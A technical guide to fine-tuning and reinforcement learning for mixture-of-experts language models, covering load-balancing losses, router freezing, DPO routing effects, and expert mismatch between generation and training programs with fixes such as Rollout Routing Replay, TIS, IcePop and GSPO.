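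Later recipes vary widely. Li and colleagues trained their LoRA adapters on batches of 144 sequences for one or three epochs, and chose the best of three learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ for each setting. In *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained full models at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, usually for three epochs, with four sequences per GPU in each update. These values are reasonable starting points, but a learning rate that works for LoRA may be far too high for full fine-tuning.

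Qiu and colleagues also tracked one run that fine-tuned OLMoE for 15 epochs on LIMA, a set of 1,000 curated examples. The experts' workloads became more even, then less even, which they interpreted as a possible sign of overtraining the router. Removing the least-used expert from each layer lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points early in the run and by 7.9 at the end, so the model came to depend more on experts that processed few tokens. With a small dataset, starting with one to three epochs and stopping when the loss on held-out examples begins to rise is safer.

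The variety of the data matters as well as its size. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares MoE and dense models that use the same computation per token, after fine-tuning both on 1,836 tasks. The table shows average scores for the dense T5 models and the MoE models with top-2 routing.

| Model size | Dense, before and after | Gain | MoE, before and after | Gain |
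|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.2 → 33.9 | 7.7 | 17.6 → 38.3 | 20.7 |
| Large | 25.7 → 42.0 | 16.3 | 19.2 → 44.5 | 25.3 |
| XL | 25.9 → 48.0 | 22.1 | 18.7 → 48.7 | 30.0 |

The MoE models gained more, partly because they started lower. Their lead after training was 4.4 points at the smallest of these sizes and 0.7 at the largest. When Zhou and colleagues skipped this broad training and fine-tuned directly on single tasks, the MoE models generally did worse than the dense ones. A dataset of only refusals is closer to a single task, which is a reason to mix in ordinary instructions. The loss of mathematical ability after safety SFT in the *MESA* study may be an example of this problem.

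### Keeping or dropping the load-balancing loss

Early evidence slightly favoured keeping the load-balancing loss during fine-tuning. In *ST-MoE*, each expert had a capacity, a fixed number of tokens it could process per batch, and excess tokens skipped it. Keeping the loss raised the SuperGLUE score by 0.8 and 0.9 points at the two smallest capacities but made almost no difference at the two largest.

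Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found in *OLMoE* that fine-tuning worked slightly better without the load-balancing loss. They trained OLMoE on about 608,000 instruction examples and then used DPO on 60,800 preference pairs, comparing runs with and without the loss. OLMoE does not limit how many tokens an expert can process.

| OLMoE after fine-tuning | Without balancing loss | With balancing loss |
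|---|---|---|
| SFT, average of seven tests | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| SFT, GSM8K | 40.5 | 36.5 |
| SFT, XSTest | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| DPO, average of seven tests | 57.7 | 57.1 |
| DPO, GSM8K | 45.5 | 42.5 |
| DPO, XSTest | 82.6 | 82.1 |

XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that resemble them. The balancing loss hardly changed the XSTest score. Muennighoff and colleagues report only one score per setting, so the 0.6-point difference after DPO could be due to chance.

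Dropping the load-balancing loss during SFT did not make the router collapse. Muennighoff and colleagues computed the loss before and after SFT without using it in training. On the SFT data it fell slightly, from 12.22 to 12.16, and they attribute this stability to routing that had largely settled early in pretraining. On GitHub code, however, it rose from 13.85 to 14.85, so routing became less even there.

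Li and colleagues tested several strengths of the loss with LoRA on three MoE models. Their average score on mathematics and intent classification fell steadily as the coefficient rose:

| Coefficient of the balancing loss | Average task score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 68.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 66.8 |
| 10⁻² | 64.6 |
| 10⁻¹ | 58.6 |

With a coefficient of 10⁻³, the general-knowledge score on MMLU-Pro was 1.2 points higher than without the loss, but the instruction-following score on IFEval was 2.5 points lower. Both tasks are narrow, so the loss may do less harm on broader data. Still, these results agree with OLMoE's, so the best default is to switch the loss off and monitor how often the model uses each expert. If a few experts begin to receive most of the tokens, Li and colleagues' results support a coefficient of about 10⁻⁴.

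### Balancing with an offset

Many newer models balance their experts mainly with the selection offsets described in the first section. After each update, the training program adjusts each offset by a small step, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for underloaded ones. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced this method and reports better quality and balance than with a balancing loss. It tested the method only in pretraining, on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, so its results do not show what happens in fine-tuning.

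Updating the offsets can change routing even if all the model's weights are frozen. In the four-expert example from the first section, experts 2 and 3 had scores of 1.5 and 1.45. Suppose expert 2 is overloaded, expert 3 is underloaded and each update changes an offset by 0.001. The gap shrinks by 0.002 per update, so the two experts tie after 25 updates and then swap ranks. A developer who wants to freeze the router must freeze the offsets too.

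Two recipes combine offsets with a small balancing loss within each sequence, with a coefficient of 10⁻³ in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) and 5 × 10⁻⁴ in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Beam team chose a relatively high value to keep the experts balanced on data unlike the pretraining data, which describes most fine-tuning sets. The team also gradually reduced the offset step to zero because it suspected that a constant step does harm once routing has settled. That is a reason to freeze the offsets in a short fine-tuning run, though neither recipe is a test of SFT or DPO.

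Both recipes also include a router z-loss, which penalises large router scores. *ST-MoE* introduced it because rounding errors grow with the size of a number. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 128.5 rounds to 128. If one expert scores 128.5 and ten others score 128, rounding makes all the scores equal and cuts the first expert's softmax weight from 0.142 to 0.091. Computing the router in 32 bits reduces such errors with little overhead.

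### Freezing the router

Freezing the router seems to have little effect on quality. Qiu and colleagues divided fine-tuning on LIMA into two halves and, in each half, froze the router, the experts or nothing. This gave nine schedules, which they tested on OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE-16B. Within each model, the average accuracies differed by less than one percentage point:

| What was frozen | OLMoE accuracy | DeepSeekMoE-16B accuracy |
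|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.16% | 64.97% |
| Router throughout | 65.15% | 64.90% |
| Router in the second half only | 65.35% | 64.90% |
| Experts throughout | 65.08% | 64.29% |

Qiu and colleagues recommend freezing the router for the second half of fine-tuning. This gained 0.19 points on OLMoE and lost 0.07 on DeepSeekMoE-16B, changes too small to support a general rule. They also report that it gave OLMoE the least harmful answers, but their results are mixed. On one set of unsafe requests, the risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 0.509 to 0.493, while the risk score from Llama Guard, another safety classifier, rose from 0.663 to 0.681.

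Li and colleagues found a possible benefit from training the router. Adding a router adapter to expert-only training barely changed the task score but reduced the drop in MMLU-Pro score from 3.3 to 2.0 points. With larger adapters on attention and experts, adding a router adapter reduced the drop from 2.2 to 0.6 points. The evidence on quality therefore does not settle whether to train the router.

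Freezing the router is still a sensible default for a small alignment dataset, because it removes one source of routing change and makes the others easier to trace. Routing can drift even then, as Kim and colleagues measured. If the router needs to adapt, a small adapter with its own learning rate gives more control than training the whole router.

### How routing enters the DPO loss

In DPO, routing differences between the trained model and the reference model can account for part of the measured preference gap. Let $\pi(y;\theta,R)$ be the probability of an answer $y$ under weights $\theta$ and expert choices $R$, and let $\theta_0$ and $R_0$ belong to the reference model. The change in log-probability then splits into two parts:

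$$\log\frac{\pi(y;\theta,R)}{\pi(y;\theta_0,R_0)} = \log\frac{\pi(y;\theta,R)}{\pi(y;\theta,R_0)} + \log\frac{\pi(y;\theta,R_0)}{\pi(y;\theta_0,R_0)}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of choosing different experts, and the second is the effect of the new weights with the old choices. Suppose the log-probability of a refusal rises from −60 to −50 during training. If the trained model scores −56 when forced to use the reference model's experts, 6 of the 10 units come from routing. DPO's preference gap is the change in log-probability for the preferred answer minus the change for the rejected one, so routing can widen or narrow it. The split is not unique, because one could instead force the reference model to use the new experts.

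If training raises an answer's probability by routing its tokens to better experts, the gain is real, and users will get that routing too. But later fine-tuning could undo the gain by routing the tokens back, even if it barely changes the experts themselves. Some of the difference from the reference probabilities may also be rounding noise, which is most likely when a developer computes those probabilities in advance with different software.

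No published work appears to measure how much routing contributes to the gap in DPO. The nearest evidence comes from RL, where one program generates answers and another trains on them. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports that about 10% of routers chose different experts in the two programs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that routing disagreed in an average of 3.69 layers per token in a model with 24 MoE layers. The spread of the differences in the model's output scores was 0.240 for tokens with no disagreement and 0.457 for tokens with at least seven disagreeing layers. This is a correlation, but it fits the explanation in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL training, that a probability ratio compares two different computations once the routing has changed.

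The size of DPO's update on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{gap})$, so noise in the gap changes how much the model learns from that pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with no gap has a weight of 0.50. A spurious gap of 10 lowers the weight to 0.27, so the pair contributes about half as much even though the model has learned nothing from it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related weakness, not specific to MoE models, in which the training signal can fade on pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

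As a simple check, the developer can compute the gap before the first update, with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) disabled. The two models are then identical, so the gap should be zero for every pair. If it is not, the developer should compute both sets of probabilities with the same program and numerical format. Later in training, the developer can measure the routing term directly by forcing the trained model to use the reference model's experts on a sample of pairs.

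OLMoE shows that DPO can work well on an MoE model without special treatment of routing. DPO raised OLMoE's average score from 54.0 to 57.7. With DPO, the dense OLMo-1B rose from 35.9 to 37.4 and the dense OLMo-7B fell from 49.3 to 49.1, but the comparison is not matched because the training data differed. KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, also averaged 57.7 on OLMoE. It scored 86.6 on XSTest, compared with 82.6 for DPO, but DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

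### What to log during training

Averages over a training batch can hide a routing problem, because the texts change from batch to batch. A better check is to run the same set of texts through the model before training and at regular intervals during it. The set should include training examples, ordinary instructions, code, harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. OLMoE's results on GitHub code show why training examples alone are not enough.

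| What to log in each layer | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of tokens sent to each expert | One expert's share keeps growing, or an expert that was in use falls to almost none |
| Entropy of those shares | A steady fall, which means that fewer experts are doing the work |
| Average entropy of the router's probabilities for a single token | A sharp rise, which may mean more near-ties, or a collapse towards zero |
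| Share of tokens with at least one changed expert | A jump between checkpoints, or a much larger change on harmful requests than on ordinary ones |
| Average overlap with the original experts | A continuing fall after the loss on held-out examples has levelled off |

If expert $i$ does a share $p_i$ of the work, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 6 bits when 64 experts are used equally. Qiu and colleagues' OLMoE models had about 5.7 bits, equivalent to 52 equally used experts. Entropy can stay constant while individual tokens switch experts, so it cannot replace a token-by-token comparison. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the overall distribution of work in OLMoE stayed about the same after SFT and DPO, but this does not show how many tokens switched experts.

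Their measure of how early routing settles in pretraining can also track changes during fine-tuning. For $M$ tokens, with $T_0(x_j)$ as the original set of $k$ experts for token $j$ and $T(x_j)$ as the current set, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{|T(x_j)\cap T_0(x_j)|}{k}$$

If one of the eight experts changes for every token, the share of tokens with a changed expert is 100%, but the overlap is 87.5%. Logging both numbers lets readers distinguish many small changes from a few large ones. Random selection would give an overlap of 12.5% in OLMoE and 6.25% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

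These measures ignore the weights that the router gives to the selected experts. *PADD* (2026) applies a complementary measure to RL, based on how much the router's probabilities change between two training steps. None of these measures has an established alarm threshold. A developer can set one by first running a short, harmless fine-tuning job, and then test refusals at any later checkpoint where routing changes much more than it did in that run.

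## Reinforcement learning when generation and training pick different experts

RL on language models usually involves two programs, each built for speed at its own job. One, such as SGLang or vLLM, generates the answers, and the other, such as Megatron-LM, computes the gradients. After an update, the training program sends the new weights to the generating program. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and in an MoE model they often route it to different experts.

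### Why identical weights can select different experts

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The generation and training programs use different GPU routines, which add numbers in different orders. The generation program may also switch routines as the number of answers in progress changes. Some teams generate in an 8-bit format and train in a 16-bit one, which makes the two programs' results differ more.

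In an MoE model, differences this small can change which expert the router picks when two have nearly equal scores. Wenhan Ma and colleagues, from Peking University and Xiaomi, measured this in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang and then ran the same text through Megatron-LM. The two systems chose different experts in 10% of routers, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. On average, about six of a token's 384 expert choices differed (eight experts in each of 48 layers).

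The disagreements were spread unevenly across tokens and layers. If each layer disagreed independently 10% of the time, more than 99% of tokens would be affected, so the disagreements must be concentrated in some tokens. Digits and mathematical symbols had some of the most, with about 17 differing choices for the token "0". Disagreement also grew with depth, from an average of 0.02 in the first layer to 0.21 in layer 36, before falling in the last few layers. It probably grew because choosing a different expert in one layer changes the input to every later router.

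Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), at Ant Group, found that the gaps between the generation and training programs' probabilities were larger at later positions in an answer and widened during training. Refusals are usually short and contain little mathematics, so these measurements may overstate the problem for safety training. The overstatement would be smaller for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before refusing.

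### Splitting the importance ratio in two

To write the importance ratio as a formula, let $\mu$ be the probability that the generating program gives to a token $y_t$, and $\pi$ the probability that the training program gives to it, both given the request and the earlier tokens. The weights at generation are $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and the current weights are $\theta$. The ratio is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t;\theta)}{\mu(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

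Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, split this ratio into two factors. With $R$ for the experts chosen in each case, the split is

$$\rho_t = \underbrace{\frac{\pi(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}},R^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}{\mu(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}},R^{\mu}_{\text{old}})}}_{c_t:\ \text{two programs}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi(y_t;\theta,R^{\pi})}{\pi(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}},R^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}}_{u_t:\ \text{outdated weights}}$$

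The factor $c_t$ compares the generating and training programs on the same weights. It is affected by expert choice because the training program may select $R^{\pi}_{\text{old}}$ where the generating program selected $R^{\mu}_{\text{old}}$. The factor $u_t$ compares new weights with old ones inside the training program, where the experts can differ because an update has changed the router or the hidden states.

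Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training program gives it 0.40 with the same weights, and an update raises that to 0.48. Then $c_t$ is 0.8, $u_t$ is 1.2 and $\rho_t$ is 0.96. The overall ratio is close to 1 even though both factors are 20% away from 1, so the factors are worth logging separately.

The original GRPO computes only $u_t$ and treats $c_t$ as 1. If each batch of answers gets a single update, $u_t$ is also 1, so nothing corrects for the difference between the programs.

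### Why the training objective needs ratios close to 1

In most RL on language models, the reward $r$ belongs to a whole answer. The exact correction therefore uses the ratio for the whole answer, which is the product of its token ratios. One answer's contribution to the exact gradient is

$$r\,\Bigl(\prod_t \rho_t\Bigr)\sum_t \nabla\log \pi(y_t;\theta)$$

The product is too volatile to use. If 1,000 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, their product is about 21,000. Common RL methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio instead:

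$$r\sum_t \rho_t\,\nabla\log \pi(y_t;\theta)$$

Zheng and colleagues show that the second expression approximates the first when every ratio is close to 1. Writing $\rho_t = 1+\delta_t$ gives

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1+\sum_t \delta_t$$

The approximation drops every term that multiplies two or more of the $\delta_t$. With 1,000 tokens at a ratio of 1.0001, the exact product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.100. At a ratio of 1.01, they are about 21,000 and 11. A single large ratio also makes the approximate gradient inaccurate. If one token has a ratio of 3 and all the others have a ratio of 1, the exact gradient gives every token in the answer a weight of 3, but the approximation gives that weight only to the token with the ratio of 3.

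A swapped expert can push a token's ratio far from 1 before training has changed any weights. It also sends part of the update to the wrong expert. In an example from *Miles v0.1* (2026), RadixArk's report on its RL software, the generating program routes a token to experts 2 and 7, while the training program routes it to 2 and 8. Expert 8 then receives an update for a token it did not help produce, and expert 7, which did, receives none. The updated model generates the next batch, so these errors can build up over a long run.

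### How Rollout Routing Replay works

Rollout Routing Replay (R3), the method that Ma and colleagues propose, makes the training program use the experts that generated the answer. It has four steps:

1. While writing an answer, the generating program records which $k$ experts each MoE layer selected for each token.
2. The training program receives this record with the answer. It computes its own router scores but runs the recorded experts instead of its own top $k$.
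3. It applies a softmax to its own scores for the recorded experts to get their weights.
4. The backward pass updates those experts and, through the weights, the router.

If $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the recorded set of experts and $s_i$ is the training program's score for expert $i$, the weights are

$$g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j\in T_{\text{gen}}}\exp(s_j)} \quad \text{for } i\in T_{\text{gen}}$$

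All other experts get a weight of zero. Qwen3 uses this form, but replay works with other weighting functions because it replaces only the selection of experts.

Suppose that in the four-expert example from the first section, the generating program scores experts 1, 2 and 3 at 2.0, 1.50 and 1.51. It picks experts 1 and 3, whose outputs of 1 and −1 give a layer output of 0.24. The training program scores expert 3 at 1.49, so it would pick experts 1 and 2 and output 1.38. With replay, it runs experts 1 and 3 and outputs 0.25. The remaining difference of 0.01 comes from the different scores for expert 3.

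The router can still learn, because its current scores set the weights. In this example, the gradient raises or lowers the score of expert 1 relative to expert 3. Expert 2 gets no signal from this token, even though the training program would have chosen it. With replay, the generating program can still choose other experts for the next batch.

R3 repeats the recorded choices in the pass that computes the old probabilities and in every update on a batch, so it removes expert swaps from both $c_t$ and $u_t$. An older form of replay records the choices in the training program and removes swaps only from $u_t$.

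*Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that, even with R3, the hidden states, router scores and expert weights can differ between the generation and training programs.

### What replay changed in the measurements

Ma and colleagues compared the probabilities from the two programs in two ways. First, they estimated the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, by averaging $c_t - 1 - \log c_t$ over all tokens, where $c_t$ is the ratio of the two probabilities for token $t$. If all tokens have the same gap, a value of 0.0015 means that the two probabilities differ by about 5% or 6%. Second, they counted the tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two.

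| Model | KL divergence, without → with R3 | Tokens per million with a more than twofold gap, without → with R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.00155 → 0.00073 | 338 → 13 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned | 0.00406 → 0.00117 | 2,250 → 216 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, fine-tuned | 0.00103 → 0.00050 | 98 → 1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0.00037 → 0.00019 | 17 → 0.7 |
| Five dense Qwen3 models | 0.00064 to 0.00094 | 9 to 62 |

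R3 reduced the divergence by 48% to 71% in the four MoE models and had a much larger effect on the extreme tokens. It brought Qwen3-30B-A3B's divergence into the range of the dense Qwen3 models, which suggests that expert swaps caused most of the extra mismatch. But even without R3, Moonlight diverged less than any of the dense models. MoE models do not always have a serious mismatch, so it makes sense to measure it before building a replay system.

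The training runs used about 100,000 mathematics problems and lasted up to 180 steps, with 2,048 answers per step. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests at each run's best checkpoint. A run collapses when its performance drops sharply. GSPO computes one importance ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) weights each token by $c_t$, up to a cap.

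| Starting model and updates per step | Method | Best score | Step of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 updates | GRPO | 48.8 | 120 |
| | GSPO | 66.8 | None |
| | GRPO with R3 | 68.1 | None |
| | GSPO with R3 | 69.0 | None |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1 update | GRPO | 62.2 | 60 |
| | GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | 105 |
| | GRPO with R3 | 71.8 | None |
| | GRPO with TIS and R3 | 70.1 | None |
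| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, 1 update | GRPO | 61.7 | 105 |
| | GRPO with TIS | 69.2 | None |
| | GRPO with R3 | 70.7 | None |
| | GRPO with TIS and R3 | 69.2 | None |

Every GRPO run without a correction collapsed, and no run with R3 did. The differences in score are weaker evidence because they come from a single run per setting. R3's lead of 1.3 points over GSPO could easily be chance. Its 5.6-point lead over TIS on the fine-tuned model is more convincing, since TIS also collapsed there.

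GRPO also collapsed in RL on software engineering tasks, after about 90 steps, with a best score of 31.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. With R3, the run stayed stable and reached 38.6%. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GRPO collapsed at step 100, while the run with R3 was still stable at step 250. GSPO had not collapsed with the first fine-tuned model, but it did at step 90 when training started from a different one, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base fine-tuned on long reasoning examples.

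Freezing the router, as is advised for SFT, did not help much in RL. A GRPO run on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base still collapsed at about step 120 with a frozen router, compared with step 105 with a trainable one. A frozen router can still choose different experts in the generation and training programs because its inputs differ between them.

### Warning signs of collapse

In Ma and colleagues' runs without R3, the divergence between the two programs and the share of tokens with a twofold gap both rose during training. That share exceeded 10% around the collapse at step 60. With R3, it stayed below 0.01%. By the time the share reaches 10%, it is probably too late to prevent a collapse, so an upward trend is a more useful warning than any fixed threshold.

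Other signs are large or erratic gradient norms and abrupt changes in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Zheng and colleagues saw entropy drop sharply in a run that collapsed after they removed the correction for $c_t$. Neither sign is specific to MoE models, but the routing record can help show whether expert swaps are involved. If the mismatch has risen and replaying the recorded experts on the same answers shrinks it, expert swaps account for much of it.

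Averaging over whole answers can also hide a mismatch that is only starting to appear at the end of long ones. Plotting the mismatch against token position would show the growth that Zhao and colleagues observed.

### Storage, cached text and multi-turn work

R3 made training on Qwen3-30B-A3B 3.45% slower in Ma and colleagues' benchmark. With two bytes per expert choice, the record takes

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times k = 2 \times 48 \times 8 = 768 \text{ bytes per token}$$

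A full batch of 2,048 answers with 32,768 tokens each would need about 48 GB, or 1.5 GB per machine when spread over 32 machines. This data stays in ordinary memory until the GPU needs it. Kimi K3, with 1,472 choices per token, would need 2,944 bytes per token, or 96 MB for one 32,768-token answer. Software that uses four bytes per choice, as Miles does, would need twice as much.

Moving the record can add more overhead than storing it. *Relax* (2026), a paper on another RL system, describes sending the record directly between GPUs to bring this overhead close to zero. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes writing the record while generation continues, then sending it with the rest of the batch.

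In multi-turn tasks, such as a coding agent that runs commands and reads the results, each turn starts with the whole conversation so far. To avoid processing it again, the generating program keeps the attention data it has already computed, known as the KV cache. Cached tokens do not pass through the routers again, so the new turn produces no record of which experts they used. R3 therefore stores the expert choices alongside the cached data and reuses both. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this increases the size of the cache by 1/128.

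The record must also line up with the right tokens. Between turns, agent software often converts tokens to text and back, which can produce different tokens for the same text. *Miles v0.1* avoids this by keeping the original tokens with their recorded experts and converting only the newly added text. *T1* (2026), a paper on training a terminal agent, reports that existing software provided the basic replay functions, but the team still had to add its own way to capture the record, align it across turns and handle failures.

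A further conflict arises when the weights change in the middle of an answer, which some systems allow so that long answers do not hold up training. Suppose the model writes part A with old weights and part B with new ones. Before starting B, the generating program usually processes A again with the new weights, which may select different experts. A's tokens came from the old choices, but B's tokens depend on the new ones, so one training pass cannot replay both correctly. Ma and colleagues describe three solutions:

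- The developer can train on A and B in separate passes, which means processing A twice.
- The generating program can force A's old experts when it processes A again, but this requires changes to that program.
- The generating program can keep A's old cached data, so that B builds on outdated data, which may lower its quality.

### Correcting or discarding mismatched tokens

Instead of forcing the experts to match, a developer can correct for the mismatch in the tokens' probabilities. TIS multiplies each token's update by

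$$\min(c_t, C)$$

where $C$ is a cap. Ma and colleagues set it to 2, and Zheng and colleagues set it to 5. If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the training program gives it 0.6, $c_t$ is 3 and a cap of 2 reduces the weight to 2. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05, the weight is 0.1. The cap prevents a few tokens from dominating the update, at the price of an incomplete correction.

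Zhao and colleagues introduced IcePop, which discards a token when $c_t$ falls outside a range $[\alpha,\beta]$. With a range from 0.4 to 5, it would keep the first token in the example and drop the second. Zhao and colleagues argue that TIS may stop improving test scores later in training because it still uses unreliable tokens for training.

In a later paper from Ant Group, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that IcePop discarded fewer tokens as training progressed, even though the gap between the generation and training programs kept growing. The number of discarded tokens is therefore a poor warning sign. They also found IcePop's range hard to set, and narrowing it to 0.4 to 5 made the gap grow dramatically.

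Guo and colleagues trace part of the problem to using the same range of probability ratios for all tokens. Suppose the generating and training programs give a rare token probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. The ratio is 0.1, so IcePop discards the token, although the difference hardly affects what the model writes. If the probabilities for another token are 0.5 and 0.9, the ratio is 1.8, and IcePop keeps the token despite the large difference. Their replacement, KPop, treats each case as a choice between the token and all others, and measures the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities. The divergence is 0.0014 for the rare token and 0.51 for the other.

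### Does filtering make replay unnecessary?

Hu (2025) argues in *online ice pop* that router replay is unnecessary when IcePop is combined with a single update on fresh answers. The single update keeps $u_t$ at 1, and IcePop removes tokens with an extreme $c_t$. Hu also considers replay complex and thinks it takes a lot of computation. Replay does require extra work for multi-turn tasks, but the measured slowdown is only 3.45%.

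Some evidence favours Hu's view. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared R3 and TIS on Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch. Across a logic test and three mathematics tests, GRPO averaged 75.2 alone, 75.2 with R3 and 78.9 with TIS. The Qwen team also found that R3 brought no gain with one update per batch, as long as the objective corrected for $c_t$. In *Relax*, R3 reduced the mismatch on Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38%, but runs with and without it earned the same rewards.

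The main evidence against Hu's argument comes from Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned model, on which training collapsed at step 105 with TIS but not with R3. The base-model comparison is less clear because TIS stayed stable and finished only 1.5 points behind R3. The studies used different training data and starting models, which may explain why they disagree. None of these comparisons includes IcePop, so they test Hu's argument only indirectly. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that IcePop alone can fail to contain the mismatch.

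Jin, Wang and colleagues also argue that replay itself biases training, because it drops the learning signal for experts that the training router would have chosen. Zheng and colleagues similarly object that replay optimises a model with forced experts rather than the model with its natural routing. This objection seems weak when both programs have the same weights, because the generating program's choice is then as natural as the training program's, and it produced the answer. The objection is stronger after several updates, when the recorded choices belong to an older model.

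Filtering can also miss a change of expert. Two experts can give the same output for a token, so swapping them leaves its probability unchanged, and TIS and IcePop do not detect the swap. The update still goes to an expert that was not used to generate the token. The practical effect is unclear, since the new expert would have produced the same result.

Replay is therefore not always necessary. With one update per batch, correcting for $c_t$ is a reasonable first step because it needs no record of the experts. If the mismatch keeps rising, replay addresses a cause that filtering leaves in place. The case for replay is stronger with several updates per batch, because routing also changes as the weights change. All these runs used rewards for mathematics, logic or code, and none measured the method's effect on refusals.

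### Released models that use replay

DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its RL training has replayed the experts chosen by the generating program since DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model released in March 2025. It calls the method "Keep Routing" and considers it crucial for stability. When training DeepSeek-V3.2, it also discarded answers with negative advantages if their average log-probability had fallen too far since generation.

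Xiaomi used R3 for MiMo-V2-Flash, with 8-bit arithmetic in both the generation and training programs (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* calls replay the most important MoE-specific change for RL stability. ZAYA1-8B sends each token to only one expert per layer, so picking a different expert replaces the entire routed output.

Other developers chose filtering, and Zhao and colleagues list GLM-5 and ERNIE-4.5-VL among the models trained with IcePop. RadixArk used replay in several of its MoE training recipes but not in its main demonstration, which trained the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on terminal coding tasks. That run generated answers and trained at the same time, and *Miles v0.1* suggests that replay may have only a limited effect in such runs because the mismatch has many other causes.

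## Reinforcement learning when updates change the choice of experts

Even if the generating and training programs agreed perfectly, RL on an MoE model could still become unstable, because each weight update can change which experts process a given token. Researchers call this router drift. It matters when a team makes several updates from one batch of answers. Extra GPUs cannot shorten the time needed to generate one long answer, so teams often generate a very large batch, split it into parts and update the model once on each part. If a team splits 8,192 answers into eight parts, the model has already been updated seven times before it trains on the last part. Asynchronous training, which runs generation and training at the same time, also trains the model on answers from an older version of itself.

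In the split of the importance ratio above, router drift affects $u_t$, the factor for outdated weights, and the mismatch between the two programs affects $c_t$.

### How far routing moves in one update

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the drift on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. After each update, roughly 10% of the experts activated for the same answer were different. If this figure counts individual expert choices, about 38 of a token's 384 choices changed, compared with the six that Ma and colleagues found between two programs with identical weights. *What Broke & Why* gives the figure as 10% of tokens, which would be a much smaller change.

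Drift can also be milder. *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and current choices of experts at the end of a GRPO run on the same model. The set of eight experts had changed for 23% of token-layer pairs, usually by a single expert, which amounts to roughly 3% of all choices. Learning rates and batch sizes differ between runs, so a developer should measure drift directly instead of assuming 10%.

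GRPO limits the effect of large ratios by clipping them. For a token in an answer with advantage $A$, the objective is

$$\min\bigl(u_t A,\ \text{clip}(u_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\bigr)$$

With a common clipping range of 0.8 to 1.27, a token in a good answer (positive $A$) stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.27. For a bad answer, the minimum in the objective leaves large ratios unclipped. If a change of expert triples a token's probability, so that $u_t = 3$, the token drops out of the update when the answer is good, but when the answer is bad it gets three times the weight of a token whose ratio is 1.

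Zheng and colleagues argue in the GSPO paper that these unequal weights add noise that builds up over long answers. Their argument applies to dense models too, but expert changes make the ratios swing more. They also found that after a collapse, going back to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings often did not rescue the run. The guide *What Broke & Why* reports that an MoE run with no remedy applied collapsed at step 10.

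### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi(y;\theta)}{\pi(y;\theta_{\text{old}})}\right)^{1/|y|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log u_t\right)$$

The ratio $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Every token in the answer gets the same weight, and clipping keeps or drops the whole answer. If one token in a 500-token answer has a ratio of 3 and the others have a ratio of 1, $s$ is $3^{1/500}$, or about 1.002.

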